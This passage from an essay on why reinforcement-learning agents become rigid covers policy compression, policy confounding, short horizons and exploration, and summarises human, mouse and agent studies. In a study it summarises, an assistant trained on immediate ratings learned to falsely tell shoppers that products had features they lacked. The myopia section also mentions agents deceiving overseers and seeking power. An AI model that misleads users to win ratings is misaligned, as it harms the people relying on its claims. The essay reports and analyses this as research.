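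To see when refusals survive, suppose P(no) is already tiny. Refusing is worth 1 more than accepting when the friend asks, so the formula multiplies the odds of refusing by e^β for the friend and by e^−β for everyone else. The next overall refusal rate is about P(no) × (0.1e^β + 0.9e^−β), and the factor in brackets exceeds 1 only if e^β is greater than 9. As long as β is below ln 9, or about 2.20, "always yes" is exactly optimal. The agent can see who is asking and the harm counts in full, but using that information would raise the reward by less than the penalty for using it.

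| β | Refuses the friend | Refuses others | I(S;A) in nats | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2.20 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0.800 |
| 3 | 55% | 0.3% | 0.134 | 0.853 |
| 5 | 94% | 0.07% | 0.285 | 0.893 |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 0.325 | 0.900 |

The P(a) term also determines who is affected by the agent's mistakes. At β = 3, an ordinary softmax policy without that term gives the wrong answer 4.7 percent of the time, regardless of who invites it. The compressed policy also gets 4.7 percent of all invitations wrong and earns the same return, but 94 percent of its mistakes concern the friend. Because it concentrates its errors there, it needs only 0.13 nats, compared with 0.21 for the ordinary softmax.

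If the friend sends a share q of all invitations, with q below one half, the threshold becomes ln((1 − q)/q). It is 0.85 when q is 30 percent, 4.60 when q is 1 percent and 6.91 when q is one in 1,000. An agent with β = 3 completely ignores an exception that comes up less often than about once in 21 invitations. A policy that has to limit its use of context therefore ignores rare contexts first.

That ordering assumes equal stakes. If accepting the friend's invitation caused a harm of 6 instead of 2, the threshold would fall from 2.20 to about 0.18, and even a very forgetful agent would sometimes refuse. Policy compression therefore can't easily explain why an agent ignores a rare context in which mistakes are disastrous.

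### Tests on people and mice

An ordinary softmax policy gives equal probability to two actions with the same expected reward. A compressed policy should give more probability to the one it uses more often in other situations. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, tested this prediction on 200 people online. In each task, people saw three images, one at a time, and had to learn which of three keys to press for each. The effect sizes below are Cohen's d, the average difference between two measurements divided by the standard deviation of that difference. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

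In the first task, one image appeared on 60 percent of trials and the other two on 20 percent each. For the two rarer images, people pressed the frequent image's key more often than the other wrong key, although both had the same chance of earning a reward (effects of 0.25 and 0.15). This preference disappeared when all three images were equally common. Among people with low policy complexity, those with a stronger preference also gained more reward from the uneven distribution, as one would expect if the bias is a way to keep the policy simple.

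For two of the images in the second task, two keys always earned a reward, and one of these keys also worked for the third image. People favoured the shared key, with effects of 0.31 and 0.34. Favouring it earned no extra reward for either image but made the policy simpler.

The third task halved the time limit from two seconds to one. Two images shared a correct key, and under time pressure people pressed that key more often for the third image too, even though another key earned more reward there (0.32). The corresponding errors on the other two images didn't increase. Policy complexity fell (0.50) while choices became more random (0.39). This counts against equating rigidity with low entropy, because people became more repetitive and more random at the same time.

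Lai and Gershman compared policy compression with an ordinary softmax learner and one that adds a working memory. Neither alternative predicts these preferences. But a habit that grew stronger with every key press would also favour the frequent key, and its effect might well be larger when time is short. So the experiments are good evidence for something like the P(a) term, but weaker evidence that the term comes from a limit on information.

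The formula also predicts the size of the bias. If the weight on ln P(a) is left free, the value that best fits a person's choices should be 1. The fitted weight was between 0.5 and 1.5 for 89 percent of 91 people learning to match responses to stimuli, and for 96 percent of 1,000 players of an online task-switching game. The theory did less well with the people whose choices depended least on the stimulus. They earned less than the best policy of the same complexity would have.

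A simple policy may reflect a different trade-off between reward and complexity rather than a mistake. Gershman and Lai (2021) examined this possibility in *The Reward-Complexity Trade-off in Schizophrenia*, using data from 49 patients with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder and 36 healthy controls. Participants learned which of three actions went with each of two to six images. The patients' policies were less complex on average, but one curve relating reward to complexity fitted both groups. Gershman and Lai suggest that the patients' apparent insensitivity to reward may partly be a quasi-rational trade-off. However, both groups fell short of the theoretical optimum, the patients by more, which they attribute to imperfect learning.

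A brain could penalize information by subtracting a *policy cost*, ln[π(a|s)/P(a)], from its teaching signal. This cost is high for an action that is common in the current state but rare in general. For the bar agent at β = 3, refusing the friend has a policy cost of 2.25 nats, equivalent to 0.75 of reward. Accepting the friend's invitation has a negative policy cost, because the agent accepts less often there than elsewhere, and this offsets 0.25 of the loss of 1 from accepting. Both answers are then worth −0.75, so the teaching signal does not change the policy, and the agent still accepts the friend's invitation 45 percent of the time.

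Gershman and Lak (2024), in *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses*, looked for a penalty on policy complexity in recordings from five mice over 55 sessions. The mice saw a striped pattern on the left or right of a screen and turned a wheel to report the side. Correct answers on one side earned twice as much water. The mice's rewards were a median of 3.1 percent from the best possible at their level of complexity. The dopamine response to the outcome was weaker when the choice had a high policy cost.

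This fits the theory, but the study used only five mice and the analysis is correlational. A mouse that sees the pattern clearly will tailor its choices more closely to it and be more confident of its reward, and an expected reward produces less dopamine whether or not the theory is right. Gershman and Lak controlled for the average reward of each choice, which only partly addresses this problem.

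When many actions are possible, people also save effort by considering only a few. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* (Liu and Gershman, 2025) combines this limit with policy compression. The options that come to mind tend to be those that work well in general, even if they don't suit the current situation. A choice among N options can carry at most log₂ N bits about the state, so a choice with one option carries none. For example, if agreeing to a request is the only option someone considers, knowing who is asking can't change their choice.

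### The same price in trained agents

A language model with billions of parameters is hardly short of the half a bit it would take to remember the friend. The capacity argument is therefore much weaker for such models than for brains, unless a developer adds the price deliberately. Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, did so in two small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake the agent has to avoid holes on its way to a goal, and in Cliff Walking it has to avoid a cliff edge. Their algorithm, MI-SARSA, subtracts the policy cost from the reward at every step. (Wu and Sims use β for the weight of the penalty, so a high β in their paper corresponds to a low β here.)

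As the theory predicts, agents with a heavier penalty had simpler policies and earned less. Wu and Sims then trained each agent on 20 versions of a world in turn, with 100 episodes in each. To make the versions, they moved the holes in Frozen Lake or added monsters in Cliff Walking. Agents with little or no penalty did much worse just after a switch than just before it. A heavier penalty made this drop smaller but also lowered the return agents reached by the end of each version.

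This seems to contradict the simplicity explanation, since the simpler policies coped better with change. Part of the reason is that an agent that never learned exactly where the holes were has less performance to lose when they move. With very heavy penalties, performance rose across switches, but Wu and Sims warn that this may only mean the agents were still learning. Wu and Sims measured the drop in performance and the final return, so their results don't establish that compressed agents relearn faster.

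The experiment also separates the two faults of a rigid policy. A heavier penalty makes an agent less responsive to its present context, but it also leaves the agent with fewer detailed habits that a change could make obsolete. To protect the bar agent against the friend's recovery, a developer could make it ignore the friend from the beginning, but the agent would then do worse while the friend is still drinking.

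### Cues that work only on the usual path

Large networks can become insensitive to context even when their capacity isn't limited. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, describe how this happens through *policy confounding*. As a policy settles, the agent keeps following the same few paths. On those paths, some easily observed cue may always coincide with a fact that matters. The network can then use the cue instead of the fact without losing reward, until something pushes the agent off its usual paths.

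The definition of confounding depends on which variables a policy can safely ignore. A *Markov* representation of the state keeps enough variables to determine the reward and predict the next representation in every state and for every action. A *π-Markov* representation only has to do this for the states that policy π visits and the actions it takes there. Suau and colleagues prove that the smallest π-Markov representation never has more variables than the smallest Markov one, and sometimes has fewer. In the extreme case, an agent that always stands still needs no variables. Confounding occurs when the representation gives the right predictions for states that the agent reaches by following its own policy, but wrong ones when the agent is placed in another state that looks the same.

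The main example is a T-shaped maze. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal that indicates which of two goals at the far end, green or purple, is correct. The correct goal gives a reward of +1, the wrong goal −1, and each step −0.1. The agent sees the signal only once but can remember it. If it always takes an upper path after green and a lower path after purple, it can then forget the signal, because its location in the corridor carries the same information.

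Suau and colleagues trained agents in this maze with PPO and then tested them with ice in the middle that made them slide from one path to the other. Their average return over ten trials dropped, and they could no longer pick the correct goal. The ice took them along routes that were also possible in the original maze, and the signal still determined the correct goal, so an agent that remembered the signal could have picked correctly.

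Something similar could happen at the bar. Suppose the agent learns to refuse the friend, and reaches the door only after accepting someone else's invitation. It then always goes in when it reaches the door, so it no longer needs to remember who called. If it later shelters from rain in the doorway after the friend has called, it goes in.

I(S;A) doesn't detect this fault. An agent that uses its location takes the same action in every state on its usual paths as one that uses the remembered signal, so all three information quantities are the same for both. Policy compression measures simplicity as the number of bits that pass from state to action, while in policy confounding, simplicity is the number of variables the policy uses. The second kind becomes apparent only when someone puts the agent in a situation that its habits would have avoided.

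Low entropy contributes here too, at an earlier stage. The shortcut becomes reliable only as the policy settles and takes a narrower range of paths. Algorithms that also learn from other policies' experience are less prone to this problem, because their data include more of the paths on which the shortcut fails.

*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) later tested whether the choice of learning signal matters. In one environment, Key2Door, the agent starts near one end of a corridor, collects a key there, and walks to a door at the other end. It can always see its location and whether it has the key. Once it consistently takes the best route, it always has the key when it reaches the door, so it can learn "at the end of the corridor, go right" and ignore the key. Such an agent fails if it starts at the door, because it tries to open the door instead of going back for the key.

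In Key2Door and two other simple environments, agents that learned from Q-values (estimates of the total return) failed away from their usual paths. Agents that learned from advantages held up. Suau explains this with an identity for the advantage when the policy sees only a reduced representation Φ of the state:

A(s,a) = [1 − P(s,a|Φ)] × [Q(s,a) − Q̃]

Here P(s,a|Φ) is the share of this state-action pair among all those that look the same to the policy, and Q̃ is the average value of the others. If the agent goes right with the key in 99 percent of the cases at the door, the first factor is 0.01 for those cases and 0.99 for a case with a share of 1 percent, such as going right without the key. Rare cases therefore count for more than common ones.

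The two methods give the same update when averaged over unlimited data. They differ in practice because training uses batches, and a small batch may contain only visits with the key. With Q-values, each of these visits pushes the agent towards "go right" at full strength.

Using advantages doesn't fully solve the problem. PPO normally uses them, and the agents in the icy maze still learned the shortcut. Suau also found that batch size and advantage normalization can strongly affect what agents learn to attend to. These experiments show that confounding happens in small environments. We don't yet know how much of the rigidity of large language models it explains, although template collapse is an obvious place to look for confounding.

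### When simplicity helps

A policy that depends little on its inputs is also little affected by errors in them. Suppose the bar agent misreads who is asking with probability ε, whether or not it is the friend. An agent that refuses only the friend then earns 0.9 − ε per invitation, while one that always says yes earns 0.80 regardless of ε. Always saying yes is therefore better when ε is greater than 0.1.

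Several groups have trained policies to be simple for this reason, mostly by simplifying sequences of actions. In *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, Saanum, Éltető and colleagues (2023) gave simulated robots extra reward for movements that a standard file-compression program could shorten. Walking compresses well because it repeats. On most of eight control tasks, their agent LZ-SAC learned faster than SAC, the algorithm it extends, and often ended with a higher return. It also did better than an agent with a penalty on I(S;A).

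The evidence that LZ-SAC is more robust is mixed. It had the highest return at every level of observation noise, but noise reduced its return to 28 percent of the original, about the same as the 30 percent for SAC. Much of its lead under noise therefore came from its higher return without noise.

*Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (You, Wang and Liu, 2025) argues that limiting I(S;A) harms performance because it deprives the policy of information it needs. Its method, TERL, instead minimizes the entropy of the whole action sequence given the sequence of states, which makes the actions easy to predict from the states. This entropy is roughly H(A|S) extended over time. Minimizing it doesn't limit how much the policy responds to its surroundings, as long as it responds consistently.

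In experiments by You and colleagues, TERL scored higher than SAC on all six simulated movement tasks, averaged over 20 runs. On one humanoid walking task, SAC scored 317 and TERL scored 479. When the robots were made 50 percent heavier, TERL kept 80.3 percent of its performance and SAC kept 73.2 percent. Under strong observation noise, TERL's advantage was only about one percentage point. LZ-SAC did worse than SAC on every task, which conflicts with the earlier results and suggests that these methods depend heavily on the details of training.

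TERL improves robustness by making behaviour more predictable, so low entropy in this sense can be a virtue. But "always yes" is also perfectly predictable, so the reward, rather than the preference for predictable actions, has to distinguish it from the policy that refuses the friend. You et al. gave predictability a very small weight, 0.00001 in five of the six tasks, and acknowledge that the preference can do harm in tasks that call for unpredictable behaviour, such as poker.

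Compression is useful when it removes something like an irregular twitch in a robot's gait, which adds no reward. It also helps to discard information that is mostly noise, like the names in the bar example when the agent often misreads them. Compression becomes harmful when it removes a distinction that changes the best action. One of Saanum and colleagues' other agents learned to send some of its motors the same constant signal. This made its actions easier to predict, but its return on the hopper, cheetah and walker tasks was only about 75 percent of LZ-SAC's.

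Whether a distinction matters depends on all the states the policy might encounter, including those its current behavior keeps it from reaching. Training reward is a poor measure of this. The bar agent loses only 0.1 reward each time it ignores the friend's invitation, which is easy to overlook in a noisy average. Until they reached the ice, the maze agents lost no reward by ignoring the signal.

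## Short horizons as the cause of rigidity

Suppose the bar agent has none of the problems described so far. It recognises the friend every time, it has tried refusing thousands of times, and it faces no penalty for using context. It can still learn to accept every invitation, because that is the best policy when the discount factor γ is low.

Accepting the friend's invitation is worth 1 − 2γ, so it beats refusing whenever γ is below 0.5. At γ = 0.4, an agent that estimates returns correctly expects 0.2 from accepting the friend's invitation and 1 from accepting anyone else's. It distinguishes the friend from the others, but it accepts every invitation because both returns are better than refusing. Since the best action is the same in every state, its policy complexity is zero, even though it isn't penalized for using context. More training only makes it more certain to accept. An entropy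 bonus would make it refuse some invitations at random, but it would still accept the friend's more than half the time.

The threshold rises as the harm takes longer to arrive. If the harm comes k steps later, the return is 1 − 2γᵏ, and the agent refuses only if γ is greater than (1/2)^(1/k). This threshold is 0.87 for a delay of 5 steps and 0.93 for 10. Even with γ = 0.99, a common choice, the agent accepts if the harm arrives 69 or more steps later.

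Just above the threshold, low entropy adds to the problem. At γ = 0.55, refusing the friend is better than accepting by only 0.1, compared with 1 in the earlier calculation of relearning times. An agent that refuses the friend one time in 1,000 would therefore need ten times as many updates, about 10,130/η, to reach an even split.

### Where a short horizon comes from

A low discount factor, γ, is the most obvious source of a short horizon. Designers may lower γ because distant rewards make estimates of the return noisy, and they can raise it again if they accept slower learning.

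Feedback can also arrive before the consequences do. Suppose the friend rates the agent's answer immediately and nobody records what happens later that evening. The recorded return is then 1 for any γ, so raising γ has no effect. The same happens if each training episode ends with the agent's answer, as in much language-model training.

Finally, the agent may have too little time left. Even with γ = 1 and complete feedback, trying something new makes sense only if enough steps remain for the agent to use what it learns. This matters most when the agent's answers are out of date.

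### What a trial is worth

Suppose a familiar action gives a reward of 0.5 at every step. An untried action has a 0.3 probability of always giving 1, and otherwise it always gives 0. One trial reveals which. The expected reward from that trial is 0.3, which is 0.2 less than the familiar action gives. But with probability 0.3, the agent gains an extra 0.5 at every later step, an average gain of 0.15 per step.

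With n steps left, n − 1 of them come after the trial. Trying is therefore worthwhile if 0.15(n − 1) > 0.2, which requires at least three steps. If the process never ends, the condition is

0.15 γ/(1 − γ) > 0.2

or γ > 4/7, about 0.57. An agent with a lower γ keeps taking the familiar action forever, however well it reads its surroundings.

The 0.15 is the *value of information*, which is the increase in the agent's expected reward from learning a fact before it chooses. An agent that knew the new action's reward would average 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 per step instead of 0.5. Information that couldn't change the choice has no value. For example, if the new action gave a reward of at most 0.4, the agent would stay with the familiar one whatever it learned.

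The required horizon grows quickly as success becomes less likely. If the untried action has a 5 percent chance of being good, the agent needs at least 20 remaining steps, or a γ above 0.947. At 1 percent, it needs 100 steps, or a γ above 0.989.

The same reasoning applies to an agent that refuses the friend and doesn't know whether the friend has stopped drinking. Suppose the chance that the friend has stopped is 20 percent, and one evening at the bar would settle the question permanently. With γ = 1, the agent loses 0.6 on average by accepting once (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1). The information then gains it an average of 0.2 per later invitation from the friend, or 0.02 per invitation overall, since only one in ten comes from the friend. The agent needs more than 30 further invitations to make up the loss.

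With discounting, a moderately short horizon can produce an agent that correctly refuses the drinking friend but never notices if the friend recovers. This happens when γ is between about 0.65 and 0.96, where the agent keeps refusing and so never checks. Above that range, the agent accepts once to find out whether the friend has recovered. Below it, the agent accepts because the possible harm counts for too little.

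### When the best strategy is not to learn

In these examples, the agent learns what it needs from one trial. If rewards are noisy, it needs several trials, and enough time afterward to make up for the reward it loses during them. *Learning Not to Learn* (Lange and Sprekeler, 2020) works out when exploration stops being worthwhile in that case.

Their agent lives for T steps and chooses between two options at each one. The safe option always pays 0. The uncertain option has an average payoff μ, which stays fixed for the agent's lifetime but differs between lifetimes. It comes from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation σₚ, so the uncertain option is usually worse. Individual payoffs vary around μ with standard deviation σₗ. An agent that tries the uncertain option n times and then commits to whichever option looks better has an expected total reward of

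−n + E[(T − n) × μ × P(estimate of μ > 0)]

The first term is the average reward the agent gives up by running the trials. The second is the reward it gets afterwards if it stays with the uncertain option because of the trials' results.

When payoffs have no noise, one trial reveals μ. Exploring is then worthwhile if the agent lives for at least 4 steps when σₚ = 2, 14 steps when σₚ = 1, and 237 steps when σₚ = 0.5. So a fourfold reduction in how much μ varies between lifetimes raises the minimum lifetime about sixtyfold. Noise raises it further. Lange and Sprekeler found a sharp boundary between conditions in which the best strategy is to explore and conditions in which it is to always take the safe option. Longer lifetimes make exploring the best strategy under more conditions.

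They then trained recurrent neural networks on many such lifetimes. Each network's weights stayed fixed within a lifetime, but it could remember its earlier choices and rewards, so training could teach it how to learn from them. Networks trained on the exploring side of the boundary learned to test the uncertain option and act on the result. Those trained on the other side had enough memory to adapt, but they learned to always take the safe option, even in lifetimes where the uncertain one was better.

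However, some of this rigidity was a mistake. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks close to the boundary, where exploring was still slightly better in theory. The networks differed only in their starting conditions, but some learned to explore and the others never tried the uncertain option. Near the boundary, the two strategies earn almost the same and everything in between earns less, so training does little to reverse a network's early drift towards either one.

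A second experiment used a six-by-six maze with a small reward in a fixed place, a medium reward in one of 5 places and a large reward in one of 11. Agents trained with short lifetimes walked to the small reward repeatedly. With longer training lifetimes, agents looked for the medium reward, and with still longer ones, they looked for the large reward. Agents trained with short lifetimes did worse than the others when later given 100 steps. A habit that is the best response to training conditions can therefore work poorly in deployment if deployment lasts longer.

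The environment in these experiments never changes within a lifetime. Lange and Sprekeler suspect that in a changing world, how long conditions last would play a similar role to the length of a lifetime. For the bar agent, checking on the friend is worthwhile only if a recovery tends to last.

### Training over longer horizons

If short horizons suppress exploration, then longer ones should bring it back. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, tested this on Qwen3-4B, a small language model. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each attempt at a task counts only for itself. Their method, LaMer, gives the agent up to three attempts in a row at the same task. After a failed attempt, the agent writes a reflection on what went wrong and reads it before the next one. The return of an action in attempt n is then

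G = g + Σ_{m>n} γ_traj^(m−n) g₀^(m)

Here g is the return within the current attempt, g₀^(m) is the whole return of a later attempt m, and γ_traj is a discount factor between attempts. At γ_traj = 0, a failed attempt gets no credit, however much the agent learned from it. At the default value of 0.6, a failed attempt that makes the next one succeed gets credit for 0.6 of that next attempt's return.

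The agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning gained little from extra attempts. In a simulated online shop, an agent trained with PPO succeeded 53.1 percent of the time with one attempt and 54.9 percent with three. In the puzzle game MineSweeper, its success rate rose from 29.7 to 35.5 percent. LaMer beat the ordinary methods by 19 percentage points in the shop, 14 in MineSweeper and 11 in the box-pushing game Sokoban. It also produced more varied sequences of moves in MineSweeper.

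This is good evidence for training across attempts, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the horizon, because LaMer also trains the agent to write reflections and to use its record of earlier attempts. Low entropy alone could also explain why a PPO agent that fails once usually fails again.

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to estimate the value of each action, with no bonus for exploring. They separately varied three conditions that they expected exploration to require. The environment had to stay the same long enough for information to be useful, the agent had to remember what it had found, and rewards in later episodes had to count. The table shows results in Frozen Lake, the grid world with holes described earlier. A score of 0 means random play, and 1 means the agent did as well as one that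 already knows the map.

| Training condition | Score |
|---|---|
| Map lasts 30 episodes on average, memory of 1,024 tokens, later episodes count | 0.670 |
| Later episodes don't count | 0.408 |
| Memory of 256 tokens | 0.120 |
| Map changes after every episode | −0.050 |

The horizon mattered here, but less than memory or a stable environment. In a simpler task, where the agent repeatedly chose among three options with unknown payoffs, ignoring later episodes made no appreciable difference. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the model's value estimates vary with its context almost as if it were sampling from the plausible payoffs. Choosing the best of these samples would resemble Thompson sampling, a standard exploration method. They acknowledge that they haven't established this mechanism theoretically.

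There may also be a simpler reason. If three options look equally good at first, a greedy agent that gets a bad result from one will switch to another, so it explores even though it places no value on information. It wouldn't switch in the earlier example, where the familiar action reliably yields 0.5 and the untried one has an expected payoff of 0.3. Short horizons are therefore most harmful when an agent already has something that works moderately well.

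Longer horizons also have drawbacks. *Learning to Explore* (2026) varied the discount factor on rewards from exploration between 0.5 and 1.0 in language-model agents. With low values, training became much like ordinary GRPO. Higher values made the agents gather more information before deciding, but with values close to 1.0, the agents took far more steps and collected redundant information that interfered with their decisions.

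### Short horizons without repetition

Myopia can also make an agent switch plans too often. Howard (2025), in *The Irrational Machine*, describes a robot that can see only part of a grid. It steps right and uncovers a new cell, which makes the route to the left look slightly better. It turns round, uncovers another cell, and now the right looks better again. The robot reacts to every new piece of information and makes no progress, which Howard calls "myopic ping-pong".

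An even simpler case needs only two cells. A robot always moves to the neighbouring cell with the lowest estimated danger. Cell A has a danger of 0.1. Its neighbours are cell B, with 0.3, and two cells with 0.9, so from A the robot moves to B. B's other two neighbours have 0.4, so the robot moves back to A and keeps alternating between A and B forever.

This robot looks excellent by the measures introduced at the start. It spends half its time in each cell and always makes the same move from each, so its policy entropy is 0 and its policy complexity is 1 bit, the most that two equally common states allow. But the robot is repeating a cycle, which measures of single actions don't detect.

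These cases show that a short horizon alone doesn't predict whether an agent will repeat one action, because repetition also depends on whether acting changes which option looks best next. Accepting an invitation doesn't change the bar agent's next comparison, so it keeps saying yes, while the robot moving between A and B turns back because each move reverses the comparison. Howard also describes another robot that is much more like the bar agent. It stays in the part of the grid it has mapped even though its goal lies outside, partly because it gives more weight to immediate safety than to what it might find.

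The two problems therefore need different remedies. Howard recommends a small penalty for undoing the last move, or a rule that the robot changes plans only for a clear improvement. Either would stop the alternation by making the robot more persistent, but more persistence would make the bar agent's problem worse. Howard's cases are constructed examples, so they show that myopic oscillation is possible but not how common it is in trained systems.

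### Rating outcomes instead of answers

When feedback comes too early to reflect the consequences, designers can try to simulate them first. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Someone who rates an answer immediately has to predict how well the advice will turn out, and the answer can make that prediction too optimistic. In *RLHS*, a language model first simulates what the user would do and what would follow, and the evaluator sees this outcome before giving a rating.

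The simulator works out the outcome from the facts, without relying on what the assistant told the user. The simulator may make mistakes, but the assistant can't improve its rating by giving the user false hope.

The main experiments used a shopping assistant. A customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and chooses among three options or buys nothing. The assistant knows the products' features, but the customer has to ask about them. The customer's *true utility* is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the feature. For a product with the feature, it is the lowest price among such products divided by the price paid. Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, the evaluator and the simulator, and provided 10,000 comparisons for training.

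Trained with PPO on immediate ratings, the assistant, Llama-2-7B, reached an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. It had learned to tell customers that products had features they lacked. With simulated outcomes, the rating was 0.41, but true utility was +0.18. When the assistant's own, much weaker model simulated the outcomes, true utility was still +0.12.

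Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B, trained with DPO, on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. DPO trains directly on the comparisons. Participants rated the assistant from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Training feedback | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
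| Simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings are nearly identical, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the better assistant.

Simulated outcomes help only with problems that they reveal. In the version that Liang and colleagues used most, customers learned about the product they had bought but not about the others. In one failure, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models qualified, at $770 and $950, but the assistant mentioned only the more expensive one and said that no other model qualified. The customer bought it and found that the racks were adjustable, but did not learn that the cheaper model had them too.

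The simulation also has to run far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues show that if it covers N steps, the estimated difference between two policies can be wrong by up to

γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible rewards. If these differ by 1 and γ is 0.9, the limit is 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. A purchase that succeeds or fails at once needs very little simulation. Advice whose effects build up over months would need much more, and the simulator's own errors would have more time to accumulate.

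These results are strong evidence that immediate ratings can train harmful behaviour. They are weaker evidence that the delay before the outcome causes the harm, because an evaluator who sees the outcome also learns facts that the assistant could have hidden. An evaluator with the product specifications could have caught most of the false claims immediately. The experiments also didn't measure rigidity directly, although an assistant that always says a product has the desired feature behaves very much like the agent that always says yes.

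### Myopia as a safety property

Some alignment researchers would like AI systems to have short horizons, or myopia. Gaining power and resources helps with almost any long-term goal, and so does deceiving the people who could interfere. An agent that cares only about the immediate properties of its next action has much less reason to do either. These researchers don't regard myopia as a complete solution. They worry, for instance, that a myopic agent might still pursue longer plans by cooperating with past copies of itself.

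One proposal is a *myopic imitator*, a system that gives the answer a certain person would give, without weighing the consequences itself. Its model of that person may include a lot of long-term planning, as long as the system chooses its output only for its resemblance to the person's answer. A writer on an alignment forum argued that such imitators could be simpler than deceptive systems, and that training which favours simple programs might therefore find them first. But the argument depended on assumptions that the writer was confident do not hold for current deep learning.

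A myopic imitator needn't be rigid. Suppose the bar agent receives a reward of 1 whenever it answers as a thoughtful person would. Refusing the friend then earns the reward immediately, so the agent learns to refuse even at γ = 0. Training on simulated outcomes works in much the same way, because the evaluator looks ahead and the assistant only has to earn a good rating. An agent's short horizon therefore causes rigidity only when the immediate reward leaves out the later consequences.

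The agent then relies on its evaluator to look ahead, including when deciding whether to explore. It won't test whether the drinking has stopped by accepting the friend's invitation unless the evaluator rewards the attempt. If it imitates someone who hasn't heard about the recovery, it will keep refusing for as long as that person would.

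## Can a policy without randomness be flexible?

In the 2025 forum exchange, the commenter argued that the teacher, like the bar agent, could have a zero-entropy policy and still be flexible if she used an authoritative voice only when it was warranted. The essayist disagreed, saying that such a teacher would be *adapted*, because she does well in her current environment, but might not be *adaptable*. If the same actions began to have different consequences, she would carry on as before.

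The essayist also describes two people with complex habits. A child learns to be nice when her mother is sober, to stay in her bedroom when her mother is drunk, and to keep some beer in the house but not too much. This policy depends heavily on context and works well at home, but years later she still follows it with women who remind her of her mother. A successful executive retires and treats her family like employees. Such policies have a high I(S;A), so their rigidity can't come from simplicity, in the sense of ignoring context.

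We can measure adaptedness as the return a policy earns in one environment, and adaptability as how quickly that return recovers after the environment changes. Adaptability depends on how the agent learns as well as on its policy. A policy with fixed parameters and no record of the past never adapts, however random it is. If it accepts half of all invitations today, it will accept half of them next year, whatever happens in between. Random actions can produce useful experience, but the agent has to learn from that experience to adapt.

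### Exploring without random choices

The commenter then argued that the best possible explorer doesn't need randomness. A Bayesian agent keeps several hypotheses about its environment, assigns each a probability, and revises the probabilities after every observation. It takes the action with the highest expected return, including the value of the information it would gain. Choosing at random would sometimes replace that action with a worse one, unless the choice was only among actions tied for best.

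In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) recall the standard result that a Markov decision process, where the state contains everything relevant to what happens next, always has an optimal policy that is deterministic. An agent that is unsure about its environment also faces such a process if its beliefs count as part of the state. A fixed rule that maps beliefs to actions can therefore explore optimally, and the agent's actions can change as its beliefs do.

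A slightly modified version of the essayist's model of the teacher shows how this works. She gets +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. At first, her usual approach fails 1 percent of the time and an alternative always fails. If the situation changes, her usual approach fails half the time and the alternative always works. Suppose she initially thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the change has happened. Her usual approach is 50 times as likely to give a wrong answer after the change as before it, so each wrong answer multiplies the odds of a change by 50. The probability of a change is 4.8 percent after one wrong answer and 71 percent after two in a row.

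At that point, her usual approach has an expected reward of 0.28 and the alternative has 0.43, so she switches. A single success with the alternative then proves that the change is real. Her rule has no randomness, but she tries something else after only two mistakes. The softmax learner in the earlier relearning calculation would need far more experience to switch.

If she had started with odds of one in a million, she would have needed four wrong answers in a row. If she had considered a change impossible, no number of wrong answers would have persuaded her. A Bayesian agent can adapt only to changes it has a hypothesis about, whereas random exploration may find an improvement that nobody thought of. Exact Bayesian planning also requires too much computation for all but the simplest problems, as Ghosh and colleagues note. So the argument proves that flexibility doesn't require randomness,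 but it doesn't give developers a practical replacement for randomness.

The essayist agreed that an ideal Bayesian would notice the change, but pointed out that the language models in Cui and colleagues' experiments don't learn this way, and people often don't either. The commenter had more confidence in people, who can form a hypothesis and choose an action to test it. By then they disagreed less about entropy than about how well people learn.

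### When low entropy does prevent adaptation

Entropy and adaptability are closely linked if the learner keeps only a point estimate of each action's value, tries alternatives only by sampling from its own policy, and stores no competing hypotheses to test. Such a learner treats an estimate of −1 for an alternative the same way whether it dates from yesterday or ten years ago. It can't tell when an estimate is worth checking, so it retries the alternative only on a rare random choice.

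Ordinary policy gradient training largely fits this description, so the slower learning that Petrenko and colleagues found in collapsed models is relevant to the essayist's case. But changing one assumption can weaken the link. Upper Confidence Bound algorithms, for example, track how uncertain each estimate is and choose the action with the highest plausible value. If they neglect an action for long enough, its plausible value rises until they choose it again, without any random draw.

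Memory can have a similar effect. On a three-option task, Rentschler and Roberts's agent scored 0.704, on the same scale as in Frozen Lake. Thompson sampling scored 0.614, and an *ε-greedy* agent, which usually takes the best-looking option but sometimes picks at random, scored 0.499. When they cut their agent's memory from 1,024 tokens to 32, its score fell to −0.052.

The agent therefore explored by using what it remembered. However, its training data came entirely from uniformly random actions, so it had already seen what alternative actions could lead to. The experiment is thus stronger evidence that an agent can explore without an entropy bonus than that it can learn without randomness.

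### What an agent doesn't know about its own actions

The commenter also pointed out that entropy depends on who is predicting the outcome. A roll of the dice is unpredictable to a person but not to a computer that can calculate how the dice will land. An agent's uncertainty about its own actions is therefore different from its policy entropy, and can be high even when the policy is deterministic. A chess program with no random element still has to search before anyone, including the program, can tell which move it will make.

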